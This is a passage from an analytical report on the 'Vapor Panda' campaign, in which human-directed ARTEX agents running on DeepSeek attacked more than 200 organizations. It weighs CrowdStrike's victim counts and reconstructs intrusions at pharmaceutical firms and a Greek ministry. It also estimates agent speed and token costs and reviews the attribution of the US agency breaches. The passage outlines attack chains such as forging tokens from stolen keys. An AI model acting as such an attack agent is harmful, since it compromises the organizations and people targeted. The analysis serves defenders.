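This is probably the break-in that CrowdStrike described. Both accounts involve a Chinese group reading official mail, and the way the breach became public fits the exposed controller. Parakalo's *Twee Griekse ministeries getroffen door cyberaanval* (2026), citing the newspaper Kathimerini, reports that a private security company had found log files from the Foreign and Justice ministries online. Greek media have identified the company as CrowdStrike.

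iGuRu.gr, however, argues that the two stories match less closely than they first appear to. The Greek reports concern two ministries, while CrowdStrike's example concerns one body. Bletsas also said that attempts on Greek systems had occurred daily for some time and had recently intensified, so the ministry could have had more than one intruder.

CrowdStrike's unnamed European country could be Greece. The target list included that country's foreign ministry, justice authorities, presidency and prime minister's office, and Greece has all of these. But CrowdStrike names Greece elsewhere in the same report, and KIberblick takes the two to be different countries.

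If the ministry's breach is the one CrowdStrike described, a government official has confirmed the break-in at one of the targets CrowdStrike documented best. That is some reason to trust the other detailed cases, such as the Latin American ministries, but it gives much less support for the targets about which CrowdStrike has published nothing.

### Nine, 12, 140 and more than 200

Four numbers from the campaign are in circulation.

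| Number | What it counts | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200 | Organizations that Vapor Panda targeted with ARTEX | 100% |
| About 140 | Organizations with confirmed or moderate-confidence evidence of a break-in | About 70% |
| At least 12 | Organizations that faced password spraying or credential scanning, in addition to the nine | About 6% |
| Nine | Organizations with confirmed post-exploitation activity | At most 4.5% |

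The figures of nine and 12 and the total come from CrowdStrike's report. The 70% figure comes from what CrowdStrike told Kapko, whose headline about 140 compromised targets is based on it.

Nine is 4.5% of 200, and the true share is slightly lower because the total was more than 200. Seventy percent of 200 is 140. If both figures count the same kind of event, nine of the 140 break-ins were confirmed and about 131, or 94%, were assessed with only moderate confidence.

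The figure of 140 is approximate because it is the product of "about 70%" and "more than 200". For example, 66% of 205 would give 135, and 74% of 215 would give 159. Kapko attributes the figure to CrowdStrike, but it is unclear whether CrowdStrike supplied it or only the percentage.

The 12 organizations make the gap harder to explain. CrowdStrike described the activity against them as spraying and scanning, which are attempts to get in. If none of those attempts succeeded, the intruders must have made the other 131 break-ins among the roughly 179 organizations that CrowdStrike did not put in either group, a rate of 73%.

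Some news outlets went further than Kapko. The summary of bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026), a Thai article from 31 October, says that the hackers broke into the systems of more than 200 organizations, which treats every target as a victim. A reader could thus find the number of hacked organizations given as nine, 140 or more than 200, all credited to CrowdStrike.

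*Asian Cyber Espionage Campaign Breached 37 Countries* (Jungco, 2026) reports that another state-aligned group compromised at least 70 organizations over about a year. Palo Alto Networks, which investigated that group, considered this a very large operation. If Vapor Panda broke into 140 organizations in 11 days, it was more than 60 times as fast. If it broke into only nine in that time, it was still about four times as fast. The comparison is rough because the two companies may not define a compromise in the same way.

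### What "moderate confidence" means

Security companies borrowed the phrase "moderate confidence" from government intelligence agencies. In American usage, it means that the information is plausible and comes from a credible source, but is not good enough or corroborated enough to support a firmer judgment. CrowdStrike has used a nearly identical definition in earlier reports, adding that such judgments are more likely to turn out wrong as new information arrives.

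"Moderate confidence" describes the evidence, not a probability. Analysts can have moderate confidence that something is very likely or only somewhat likely. So the phrase does not mean that half of the 131 break-ins, or any other fraction, happened.

CrowdStrike also uses "moderate confidence" for very different kinds of judgment. Digital Terminal's *CrowdStrike Unveils WARP PANDA, a Sophisticated China-Nexus Threat Actor* includes a moderate-confidence forecast that another Chinese group would continue collecting intelligence, which CrowdStrike based on the group's skill and its interest in long-term access. In the South Korean case, CrowdStrike had moderate confidence about an attacker's language and motive. A judgment that somebody broke into a particular server should rest on more direct evidence than either of these, but CrowdStrike has not said what its evidence was.

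Suppose the invented accounting firm's old client portal appeared in Vapor Panda's target file, and a transcript showed an agent trying a password and reporting a successful login. If the record ended there because the controller was no longer exposed, an analyst might reasonably have moderate confidence in a break-in. The portal might have let the agent in, or the agent might have misread an ordinary redirect to the login page, as ARTEMIS did in the university test. Someone at the firm could find out in a few minutes by checking its login records, but CrowdStrike would first have to reach someone there who was willing to look.

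The total depends heavily on how many of these judgments are right. If a quarter of the 131 were real break-ins, Vapor Panda got into about 42 organizations; if half were real, about 75; and if nine in ten were, about 127. A large share of the 131 could also be wrong for the same reason, if CrowdStrike inferred most of the break-ins from one kind of agent report and agents often got that kind of report wrong.

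### Why the figures may measure different things

The simplest explanation is that the figures of nine and 140 refer to different stages of an intrusion. The 140 would then include the nine as well as organizations where the intruders got in but had so far done nothing else.

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike gave this reading some support when he told Kapko that it costs the attackers very little to run a "mass-exploitation campaign" and leave a web shell behind. That would suit Vapor Panda's access-development mission, since the attackers could plant web shells on a hundred servers in a week and return only to the useful ones. But his remark fits the reading awkwardly, because some analysts would count planting a web shell as post-exploitation activity.

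Mass exploitation would also make a 70% success rate less surprising, although that rate is far above what GTG-1002 and Storm-0940 achieved. An attacker can scan the internet for servers with a particular flaw and target only those. Most of the attacks would then succeed because the attacker had already excluded the organizations where they would have failed. This can't explain every target, since nobody chooses a particular country's foreign ministry that way.

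Some of the access may have predated the campaign. Vapor Panda had been breaking into networks since 2021, and in the Greek case the operator gave the agent a file from 2022 and a key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak. If the group also gave ARTEX passwords or footholds it already had in other networks, CrowdStrike could correctly describe those organizations as compromised even though the agents had not broken into them during the 11 days.

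The figures may also come from different evidence. CrowdStrike could have confirmed the nine from its customers' machines, or with the victims' help, and estimated the 70% from the exposed files. Another of its statistics is consistent with this. CrowdStrike told Kapko that it had observed 126 attacks by groups using AI agents in October, up from about 45 in September. That total covers all such groups, yet it is smaller than the 140 organizations that Vapor Panda alone is supposed to have compromised that month, so CrowdStrike evidently didn't count each of the 140 as a separate attack. It may have counted only the attacks it saw at its customers, or treated a job covering many organizations as one attack.

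The percentage might not apply to all 200 organizations. Kapko writes that it is a share of "Vapor Panda's targets", which most naturally means the full list. But if CrowdStrike meant only the organizations that the agents seriously attacked, and not those they just scanned, multiplying the percentage by 200 gives the wrong number.

A less likely explanation is that analysts worked through more of the files in the day between the report and Kapko's article. A rise from nine to 140 would be remarkable for one day, and CrowdStrike would have had good reason to announce it.

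Vapor Panda probably got into more than nine organizations, because the standard for counting those nine was strict and the group was attacking on a large scale with a tool that works on many targets at once. How many more is unknown. "About 140 compromised" is a fair report of what CrowdStrike told a journalist only if it includes CrowdStrike's qualifier, "moderate confidence".

As of early December, CrowdStrike did not appear to have publicly reconciled the numbers. Its one-line description of its report mentions only "multiple high-value targets". On 3 November, Zorz gave the figures of nine and 12 but left out the 70%. The summary of the FBI's alert, issued ten days later, gives no victim count for this campaign. On 2 December, Trent listed all three figures, attributing the 70% to "press comments", but did not explain how they fit together.

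### Whether all nine had the BLOODALCHEMY backdoor

Most accounts say that the attackers installed BLOODALCHEMY at all nine organizations. Zorz, Trent and Bot Mutiny each write that CrowdStrike confirmed activity at nine organizations "where" the attackers deployed it, and The Hacker News says much the same. Red Code reports more narrowly that the attackers used the malware against government organizations in Latin America and the Middle East.

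All five accounts summarize the same report, so the agreement of four against one is weaker evidence than it seems. CrowdStrike may have listed everything it saw across the nine organizations in a single sentence, including the backdoor, password spraying and network scanning. A reader could easily think that all of it happened at every organization. Red Code is a weaker source than the others, but it gives a detail about the victims that a careless writer would be unlikely to add by accident.

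Both versions are correct if all nine were government bodies in those two regions. The nine would then exclude the two pharmaceutical companies and the Greek body, even though taking over an enterprise administrator's account is plainly post-exploitation activity. If those three are among the nine, either some of the nine did not have the backdoor or Red Code's list of places is incomplete.

The attackers installed BLOODALCHEMY at some, and possibly all, of the nine, including government organizations in Latin America and the Middle East. The malware may therefore directly tie fewer than nine organizations to Vapor Panda.

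## How the human operator and the agents divided the work

Some messages in the transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered are labeled "human instruction", which distinguishes the operator's orders from what the agents wrote. Investigators rarely get evidence like this. They usually see only the commands that reach a victim's machine and have to guess whether a person or an agent chose them.

Only a little of this material is public: one instruction in full, paraphrases of a few others, and short descriptions of three intrusions. They fit Zorz's summary that a person picks the targets and sets the goals while a language model decides which commands to run. But the operator also gave the agents stolen material and intervened during intrusions.

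### What the operator told the agents to do

According to The Hacker News, the operator directed the agents to write web shells, extract the passwords of domain administrators (the people who control an organization's whole Windows network), and list which machines had endpoint sensors. So the operator made some of the technical choices, such as using web shells, but left the agents to work out how to get the passwords. Trent reports that at a global pharmaceutical company, the operator steered the agents toward Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor.

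Several accounts say that the operator intervened "at decision points", but it is unclear whether the agents waited for approval at those points. GTG-1002's operators had to approve certain steps before their framework continued. If Vapor Panda's agents also waited, an intrusion would have stalled whenever the operator was asleep or busy with another target. If the operator was instead monitoring the agents and interrupting them, they would have continued without the operator, perhaps making worse choices.

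ARTEX itself doesn't require such pauses, according to Gibson's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), which summarizes Check Point's research on other attackers.

The size of the campaign also limits how closely anyone could have supervised it. One operator working ten hours a day for all 11 days would have had 110 hours, or an average of 33 minutes for each of 200 organizations, including the time spent choosing them and reading the results. Three operators would have had about 100 minutes per organization. An operator would probably have spent hours on a target such as a foreign ministry and ignored most of the others.

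Nothing published suggests that the agents chose whom to attack. The controller held files of targets, so the operator probably gave ARTEX prepared lists. One job covered 19 American organizations. The operator may have used a language model to help compile the lists, but a person decided to spy on foreign ministries.

### What the agents did between instructions

The agents explored each target, tried several routes at once and moved to another when one failed. No one has published a figure for how quickly Vapor Panda's agents changed route, but *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives one for an agent that attacked an Argentine healthcare organization. After a firewall or access control blocked its first attempt, the agent switched to another route in 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five password hashes (passwords stored in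 scrambled form) from the server that controlled the network's accounts.

That attacker used Claude Code. A "Supervisor" agent chose the next task and an "Executor" agent carried it out, much like ARTEX's planners and workers. A person can also change approach in half a minute, but can't do so on several targets at once or for days without a break.

CrowdStrike's descriptions of three intrusions give more detail about what the operator and the agents each did. All three intrusions succeeded, so they don't show how often the agents got stuck or needed the operator to intervene.

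### The pharmaceutical company

Large companies often let staff log in once and then open many applications. A central login service confirms each person's identity by sending the application a signed statement, and the application should reject any statement without a valid signature. At one pharmaceutical company, the agent found a system that accepted an unsigned statement. It combined this weakness with a flaw in how software read structured documents to reach an internal service that gives cloud servers temporary credentials.

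The credentials gave far more access than they needed to. According to The Hacker News, the attackers obtained a role that could issue administrative commands to thousands of cloud servers and later recovered an enterprise administrator's account.

The accounts of this break-in credit the agent with connecting the weaknesses and mention no human help beyond the choice of target. There may have been none, but CrowdStrike's description is mostly a list of technical steps and could easily leave out an instruction the operator gave during the attack.

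The agent contributed mainly by combining weaknesses that a company might have treated as separate, minor problems. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that AI agents in general are "connecting the dots at a volume that we're not used to seeing".

A signature check would have stopped this attack chain at the start. Even if the check had failed, a narrower cloud role would have limited the agent to controlling a few servers instead of thousands. CrowdStrike recommends both precautions, according to KIberblick, and neither is specific to AI.

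### The container environment

Companies that run their software in containers use an orchestration service to start, stop and update the containers, so the service should require a login. In one of the three intrusions it did not, and the attackers used it to gain root access to the containers that ran the organization's live systems. According to KIberblick, the organization was a second pharmaceutical company.

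The attackers planted web shells and read the stored administrator passwords of individual Windows machines. They then exploited a permission setting to impersonate a more privileged account, according to The Hacker News.

The operator's work is harder to distinguish from the agents' in this intrusion. The transcripts contain orders to write web shells and extract administrators' passwords. This intrusion also involved web shells and administrator passwords, so some of those orders may have come from it, though none of the accounts makes that connection. The agents probably found the unprotected service, since finding one mainly requires checking many systems, but the operator could have pointed them to it.

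Requiring a login would have blocked the route into the containers, but it might not have stopped the intrusion. The order of the steps is unclear. If the attackers planted the web shells first, they may have been able to target the Windows passwords without using the containers. In that case, the organization would also have needed to restrict which accounts could read those passwords.

### The Greek government body

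The operator's contribution is clearest in the attack on the Greek government body. According to CrowdStrike, as quoted by Zorz, the operator gave the agent a copy of the mail server's directory from 2022. The file contained authentication keys that the server used to check whether login tokens were genuine. The agent used these keys to forge an administrator's token and read people's mailboxes.

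In one user's sent mail, the agent found settings for the organization's VPN, the encrypted connection that lets staff reach the internal network from outside. It used these settings and a VPN key from the operator to get into that network. The operator said the key came from an email leak in May 2024, but CrowdStrike doesn't appear to have confirmed this.

The source of the 2022 file is also unknown. Vapor Panda had been breaking into mail servers since 2021, so it may have stolen the file itself and kept it for four years. It could also have gotten the file from another group.

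Without the operator's old file, the agent would have needed another way into the mail server and might not have found one. A skilled person who had the file could have done the rest without an agent, so the file probably mattered more in this intrusion than the agent's speed.

The agent saved the operator some tedious work, such as looking through sent mail for anything useful. It may also have supplied knowledge that the operator lacked, but the published description doesn't establish whether the operator explained how to use the keys or the agent worked it out.

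If the organization had replaced the keys at any time in those four years, the agent could not have used the 2022 file to forge a token. CrowdStrike wrote that the organization had "likely" not replaced them since the export, and the agent's success makes this almost certain for the keys it used. The organization could also have cancelled the VPN key, and had 29 months to do so if the operator was right about where that key came from.

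### Testing the speed figures

Kapko reports that Vapor Panda's requests came as often as every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. Meyers told Kapko that CrowdStrike could see ARTEX exceed 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person at a keyboard.

The two ARTEX figures are consistent if several agents were working at once. If each request produced one command, a single stream of requests would yield at most 360 commands an hour, so it would take at least five streams to exceed 1,500 an hour.

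An attack on one of Amazon's honeypots suggests that this pace is realistic for a single agent. Columbus reports that Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said an AI agent completed the attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds, during which the honeypot logged 94 events. That is about one event every eight seconds, or 440 an hour. Moses also said the agent could respond in less than half a second, so it could work much faster in short bursts. At its average pace, producing 1,500 events an hour would take about four such agents.

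According to Bot Mutiny, CrowdStrike says the agents pursued several attack paths at once. That is better evidence of parallel work than the arithmetic, which isn't proof because Kapko's article doesn't define a request or a command. A request might be a message from an agent to DeepSeek or to a victim's server. In the first case, one reply could contain four or five commands, and a single stream could account for all 1,500. In the second, one command could set off thousands of requests, as a network scan does. In the DIVD attack, there were about 180 requests for every script.

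The comparison with human hackers is also inexact. The figure of 1,500 commands may be the total for a whole controller in a busy hour, while 40 presumably describes one person working on one intrusion, so the ratio of about 38 to 1 may not show how much faster an agent works than a person. Meyers gave Columbus less precise figures, about 1,500 commands an hour for AI agents in general and "dozens" for people, so the higher figure may not be a measurement of Vapor Panda's campaign.

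If the controller did send 1,500 commands an hour and spread them evenly over 200 organizations, each organization received only 7.5 an hour, far fewer than a person concentrating on one target would send. The agents certainly didn't divide their effort so evenly, but a high total need not mean a fast attack on any particular victim. Much of the gain may have come from attacking many organizations at the same time.

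CrowdStrike's figures don't include the share of Vapor Panda's commands that got the attackers any further. Meyers told Columbus that the quality is "pretty high because of AI", and Moses said that the agent in Amazon's honeypot made no syntax errors. But a correctly written command can still be pointless, as the agents in the Incalmo experiments showed.

### What 1.4 billion tokens cost

The planning agents in one intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, which would cost about 1,400 times the provider's price per million input tokens.

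In late 2025, DeepSeek charged 28 cents per million input tokens for its V3.2 model, or 2.8 cents for repeated input still stored on its servers. The table applies those prices to the 1.4 billion tokens to give an idea of the scale.

| Share of input charged at the lower price | Cost of the planning agents' input |
|---|---|
| None | $392 |
| Half | About $216 |
| 90% | About $74 |
| All | About $39 |

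These prices are about a year old, and DeepSeek has released newer models since. The accounts also don't name the version that Vapor Panda used. The actual bill could have been several times higher or lower.

The discount could have made a large difference because the agents reread so much. It generally applies only when a request begins with the same text as an earlier one. A long record qualifies if new text is added only at the end, but an extract from ARTEX's shared graph might change with each new finding and would then have to be processed again at full price. The last row of the table is therefore a lower limit, since the agents had to read everything at least once.

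The token count also fits the reported speed. If the intrusion lasted the full 11 days and the planners sent DeepSeek one request every ten seconds, they would have sent about 95,000 requests averaging nearly 15,000 tokens each. At the same rate over only two days, the average would have been about 81,000 tokens, or less if several planners were working at once. Both averages are plausible, given how much agents reread.

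The table omits the planners' output tokens, which probably added little to the bill. One output token for every hundred input tokens would have added about $6 at the late-2025 price of 42 cents per million output tokens. The workers' tokens are a larger omission. If the workers and the main agent together used nine times as many input tokens as the planners, the undiscounted bill for the intrusion would rise to about $3,900.

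The Hacker News reported that the attackers paid for their second model by subscription, so if it processed any of the 1.4 billion tokens, those tokens may not have increased the bill.

Planning on this scale for 200 organizations would have cost $78,400 without the discount. The real total was probably much lower, because many targets may have received little more than a scan. Even the high estimate is small for a group that spies on foreign governments. The $392 per organization would pay for about six and a half hours of a professional tester's time at the $60 an hour used in the university study of ARTEMIS.

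Meyers was therefore probably right to tell Kapko that attacking so many targets costs the group "very little", at least in AI fees. The token bill does not include the operator's time, the servers, the BLOODALCHEMY backdoor or whatever it took to get the old Greek keys.

### Autonomous, automated or human-directed?

The FBI calls ARTEX an "autonomous" framework in its alert, and Kapko calls it "automated". CrowdStrike, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, describes the campaign as "multiple simultaneous engagements directed by a human operator". The evidence gives some support to all three descriptions.

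The best evidence for calling the agents "autonomous" comes from the pharmaceutical company, where an agent apparently combined several weaknesses to gain an enterprise administrator's account. If a hired tester had been given only the company's name and had gained that account, most people would say the tester had worked independently. The command rate also supports the label, since nobody can read and approve a command every 2.4 seconds.

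DIVD also attributed its own breach to an agent acting autonomously, but it saw the attack from the victim's side and could not have seen any instructions an operator gave the agent. CrowdStrike could see the operator's instructions only because the attackers exposed their controller. With only the pharmaceutical company's logs, CrowdStrike might also have called the attack autonomous.

"Automated" describes the password spraying and scanning well, since attackers were doing both with ordinary scripts long before language models. Those attempts may be all that happened at many of the 200 organizations. The word also avoids exaggerating what the AI could do. Meyers told both Kapko and Columbus that agents are mostly using known methods faster. But ordinary automation follows steps that a programmer has set in advance, so the word doesn't convey how an agent adapts to what it learns when it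 reads someone's sent mail and uses the VPN settings it finds there to enter another network.

The term "human-directed" fits the Greek case best, where the operator supplied both the 2022 keys and the VPN key. It also fits the orders the operator gave during intrusions. Trent argues that the operator was still essential, and was mostly steering instead of typing. But the term can suggest close supervision, and one person could not have closely supervised attacks on 200 organizations in 11 days.

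"Human-directed" is the most accurate of the three for the whole campaign, because a person set the goals, provided some of the means and changed the course of at least some intrusions. "Autonomous" is fair for the stretches between instructions, if it doesn't imply that the agents picked the targets. The amount of human direction probably also varied a great deal between intrusions. The published examples come from intrusions that CrowdStrike thought worth describing, and the operator may have given them more attention too. At less important targets, the agents may have received only an initial goal.

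CrowdStrike could make it much easier to judge how autonomous the agents were by publishing how many human instructions the transcripts contain and how long the agents worked between them. An agent that needed five instructions in three days would be much closer to autonomous than one that needed five an hour.

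## Other attackers' use of such tools, and the breaches of US agencies, November and December 2026

In the five weeks after CrowdStrike's report of 29 October, security companies and US officials described more attacks that used ARTEX or similar tools. The most serious reports were of breaches at US government agencies, including the CIA and the FBI. Unnamed officials blamed hackers tied to China, but no source has publicly connected the breaches to Vapor Panda.

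### What CrowdStrike's counts measure

CrowdStrike gave three figures for AI-run attacks during the autumn, and they are easy to misread as one rising series.

| Period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days to early September | About 26 | Attackers who used agents |
| September | About 45 | Attacks by such attackers |
| October, up to the 30th | 126 | Attacks by such attackers |

Nicole quotes Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike as saying at the company's own conference that it had tracked 26 "agentic adversaries" in 30 days, more than in the year before. So the figure counts attackers, not intrusions, and one attacker can hit many organizations. If each of the 26 attacked just two organizations, there were more attacks in those 30 days than CrowdStrike counted in September.

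The September and October figures are comparable because Kapko reports both as attacks. The number rose 2.8-fold, with October not quite over. A single increase isn't enough to establish a monthly rate, though Kapko describes it as growth of almost threefold a month.

Some of the increase may come from better detection. CrowdStrike can count only the attacks it sees and recognizes as the work of agents. ARTEX is noisy, so an attacker who switched to it from a quieter private tool might enter the count without attacking more often. Much of the growth is probably real, though. DIVD, the South Korean authorities and Microsoft all reported agent-driven attacks in the same two months, and none of them relied on CrowdStrike's count.

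Meyers also described an agent that ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes for Vault Panda, another Chinese group. That is about three-quarters of the hourly rate he later gave for ARTEX, so Chinese espionage groups were already working at a similar pace by early September. He named Revenant Spider among the criminal groups that had used an agent in an intrusion, and said that agents were now part of ransomware operations.

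### CyberStrikeAI against educational institutions

On 2 November the Russian security company Kaspersky described attacks on educational institutions in parts of Africa and Latin America. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, which is written in Go and, like ARTEX, is an open-source framework for penetration testing. According to Zorz, the campaign does not appear to be connected to Vapor Panda's.

The language model runs on the attackers' server, where it plans the next steps and writes the commands. A small program on the victim's machine carries them out and has no AI in it. An investigator who found only that program might have no reason to suspect that a model was directing it.

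People did the first part of the intrusion themselves, and the agent took over much later:

- The attackers broke in by hand through a compromised database server and spent about a day exploring.
- They then did nothing visible for two weeks.
- Once they had installed the agent's program, the agent needed two minutes to secure a way to stay on the machine and survey it. It spent about five hours mapping the wider network.
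- A few days later, in less than an hour, the attackers used the agent to move to other machines, collect passwords and export a database.

The domain administrators' accounts were compromised three to four days after the agent arrived and about two and a half weeks after the original break-in. The agent's described work adds up to only about six hours. Most of the time was spent waiting, which Zorz does not explain. The attackers may have been checking whether anyone had noticed them, or busy with other victims.

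This case shows why the speed figures for ARTEX can be misleading. An intrusion can take weeks even if the agent works very quickly in bursts, because people still decide when to start the next burst. In this case people also found the way in, which Vapor Panda's agents apparently did themselves at some targets.

Kaspersky did not attribute the campaign to a known group. The scripts contained comments in Chinese, and the attackers used a Chinese online service called dnslog and restarted their server mostly during business hours. These clues suggest a Chinese-speaking operator, but they don't show who the operator worked for. The targets could fit either a criminal or a government, because schools and universities hold personal data that a criminal could sell, and universities also hold research that a government might want.

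### Microsoft's list of six groups

On 6 November, Microsoft published *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector*, about a criminal group it calls Storm-3358. Financial companies had already been the main victims of ARTEX in South Korea.

One criminal gang that Microsoft has seen using ARTEX may be based in Cambodia. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) places it there and links the claim to a story about attacks on financial firms. The gang is probably Storm-3358, although YAC News doesn't name it.

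On 25 November Microsoft named six groups that had used ARTEX:

| Group | Microsoft's name points to | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940 | No country | China-aligned espionage |
| Crystal Typhoon | China | State-backed |
| Salt Typhoon | China | State-backed |
| Onyx Sleet | North Korea | State-backed |
| Pearl Sleet | North Korea | State-backed |
| Storm-3358 | No country | Criminal |

The six are three Chinese state groups, two North Korean ones and one criminal gang. YAC News counts two of each, apparently because it took both "Storm" names for criminals. But that label does not mean a group is criminal, and Arghire (2026), in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*, calls Storm-0940 state-sponsored.

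The groups used ARTEX to survey networks, attack passwords and exploit web applications. Greig quotes Microsoft as saying it had recently reported separate campaigns in which attackers used the tool to search public code for exposed secrets, compromise a supplier and scan for vulnerable systems. Microsoft also said that ARTEX can get from first scouting to lasting, privileged access within minutes, depending on the attacker's setup and the target's defenses. That is much shorter than the FBI's figure of under three hours, but it describes what the tool can do in favorable conditions rather than an average.

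The list is probably incomplete, since Microsoft's summary gives the six names as examples. Vapor Panda may be missing because Microsoft knows the group by another name or has not seen its attacks.

Because both governments and criminals used ARTEX, finding it in the breaches of American agencies would reveal little about who was responsible. By late November, investigators who found traces of the tool had to consider at least two governments and an unknown number of criminals.

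### What happened at the American agencies

The reports concern three separate systems. The best documented is a network for analyzing open-source intelligence (information from public or commercial sources). The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article of 24 November, reports that the breach affected the CIA; the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US spy agencies; and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images.

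The other two incidents had become public four days earlier. One was at the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country use to share information about suspects. The other, at the Agriculture Department, affected applications used to pay farmers.

| System | On record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source intelligence network | ODNI confirmed an intrusion, according to YAC News | The breach exposed some unclassified data, and the hackers probably used ARTEX |
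| FBI crime database | President Trump and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, acknowledged an incident | The FBI was investigating an apparent breach |
| Agriculture Department | The department confirmed that a cyber threat had forced its farm payment applications offline | China-linked hackers using ARTEX were probably responsible |

The intelligence breach was real, but probably less damaging than the mention of the CIA suggests. One of the Times's sources said the problem had been resolved, and an ODNI official said it had not disrupted critical capabilities. According to ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026), a source told the news site CyberScoop that the intrusion caused a disruption but exposed little and didn't touch classified networks. The three agencies also appear to have shared the affected system, so a single break-in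 could have affected all three.

Unclassified data can still be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The Times points out that such systems hold commercial data that can be very revealing when combined with other information. An intruder might also learn which people, places or companies the analysts had looked up, though none of the accounts reports that this happened.

Much less is known about the FBI's case. The bureau had made no public statement by 4 December. Trump told Fox News on 21 November that the breach was "not good", which the Times treated as an apparent confirmation. The next day, Clayton told ABC that the FBI had "an incident" and was dealing with it in the ordinary course. Neither man said what the intruders had reached. The intruders could have read a few records or copied a large part of the database.

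It is unclear whether the intruders disabled the Agriculture Department's payment applications or staff switched them off as a precaution, as organizations often do. If staff switched them off, the disruption is little evidence of how far the intruders got.

These incidents were also separate from the technology outages that month. Officials said the days-long failure of the National Security Agency's internal network was not a cyberattack, and they traced the grounding of flights to router maintenance.

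### How unnamed officials came to blame China

On 24 November the Times reported that investigators did not know who had broken into the intelligence network. Two people familiar with the matter said some early signs, including the use of ARTEX, suggested China. The use of ARTEX was weak evidence, since attackers in any country could have downloaded it.

Ten days later, on 4 December, the Times reported that hackers tied to China were "most likely responsible" for several recent intrusions, as quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026). According to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), the officials were now "more confident" and counted the breaches at the FBI and the Agriculture Department among those intrusions.

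According to YAC News, the officials cited the use of ARTEX, other forensic details, and the choice of targets as evidence. The forensic details could be strong evidence, since investigators might have recognized malware or servers from earlier Chinese operations, but the officials did not publish them, so outsiders can't tell. The choice of targets is helpful for only some of the breaches. China, like many other foreign governments, would like to see what American intelligence analysts are reading, but a farm payment system is a more obvious target for thieves than for spies.

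The officials also did not say which part of the Chinese state, if any, the hackers worked for. "China-affiliated" could refer to the Ministry of State Security, the military, a private contractor or several unconnected groups. None of the accounts includes evidence that the same people broke into all three systems.

Officials and researchers told the Times that so many successful break-ins at once were unusual for Chinese operators. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports the officials' explanation that AI most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession. Vapor Panda's campaign makes this plausible, but two or three groups using the same popular tool in the same month would produce the same pattern.

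Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found the attribution unsurprising. Cary told the Times that China's security services have long lists of targets, including well-defended agencies, and are often among the first to use a better tool. This is a good reason to suspect those services, but it applies to Chinese hackers in general and isn't based on evidence from these three systems.

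US agencies have said much less on record. On 30 November CISA confirmed that it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" in which attackers used ARTEX and similar tools against federal civilian agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure organizations. The Agriculture Department is a federal civilian agency, so its case may be among them, but CISA named no victims and blamed no country. As of the evening of 4 December, neither ODNI nor any of the agencies in the Times report had publicly identified the attackers.

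### The server that SpyCloud examined

SpyCloud, a security company in Texas, shared research with the Times about a server that the hackers appeared to be renting. It found that activity on the server matched the working day in China.

This is the only technical evidence about the breaches that has a publicly known origin, and it deserves some weight. Agents can run all night, so a pattern of office hours suggests that people were starting the jobs or watching them closely. However, applying this pattern to the breaches requires assuming both that the people using the server broke into the agencies and that they live where their working hours suggest.

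The working hours do little to distinguish between the six groups on Microsoft's list of known ARTEX users. Cambodia is one hour behind China and North Korea is one hour ahead, so a criminal in Phnom Penh or an officer in Pyongyang who kept normal hours would be active at nearly the same times as somebody in Beijing. The hours do make an attacker in Europe or the Americas less likely, unless that person worked nights.

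A list of the exact times would be more informative. Analysts could check for lunch breaks, weekends and national holidays, which differ from country to country. They could also check whether the server was active when each agency's logs recorded an intruder. A match would be much stronger evidence of a link to the breaches than the time of day is.

### China's response, and reasons for doubt

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese Embassy in Washington, told the Times that China opposed the spread of disinformation for political purposes and "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China". Liu also called for countries to work together on new rules for AI and cybersecurity. The published excerpts of these comments do not mention ARTEX, the rented server or any of the three breaches individually. The embassy did not immediately answer a separate request from Reuters, according to AsiaOne's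 *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). It had posted no statement on its website by the evening of 4 December.

China denies nearly every such accusation, so its denial is weak evidence either way. But American officials recently had to retract part of an earlier accusation. In August the Justice Department said that hacking tools run by a contractor in Nanjing had been used to break into several American institutions. YAC News reports that the department then corrected its announcement because the Senate and the Federal Reserve had been targeted but not breached. The Chinese embassy had complained of a smear in that case too.

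The same confusion between targets and victims could affect the new reports. The Times wrote that it was unclear how serious the breaches were and whether they went beyond the opportunistic probing common in earlier cases. Officials acknowledged that something happened at all three places, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the intruders obtained much of value from the FBI or the Agriculture Department.

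Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, said in remarks quoted by Constantin that attackers who use these tools to move very fast give up stealth and depth. The intelligence breach fits that description fairly well, since the intruders reached an unclassified system and were discovered. But this doesn't show that all such attacks are shallow, because a quieter intrusion into a more important system might not have been found yet.

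American politicians disagreed about how much the breaches mattered. In November, Trump played down recent disruptions, saying "It's life". Shortly before a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, he also said that the two countries spy on each other. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the December report "a call to action" and urged the administration to rebuild CISA, which has lost staff to job cuts.

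### Whether Vapor Panda was involved

None of the published accounts attributes the breaches to Vapor Panda. The officials quoted by the Times did not name any group. IANS mentions CrowdStrike's finding of more than 200 targeted organizations in the same article, but as a separate example of attackers' use of ARTEX. The two are easy to confuse because both involve China-linked hackers and the same tool.

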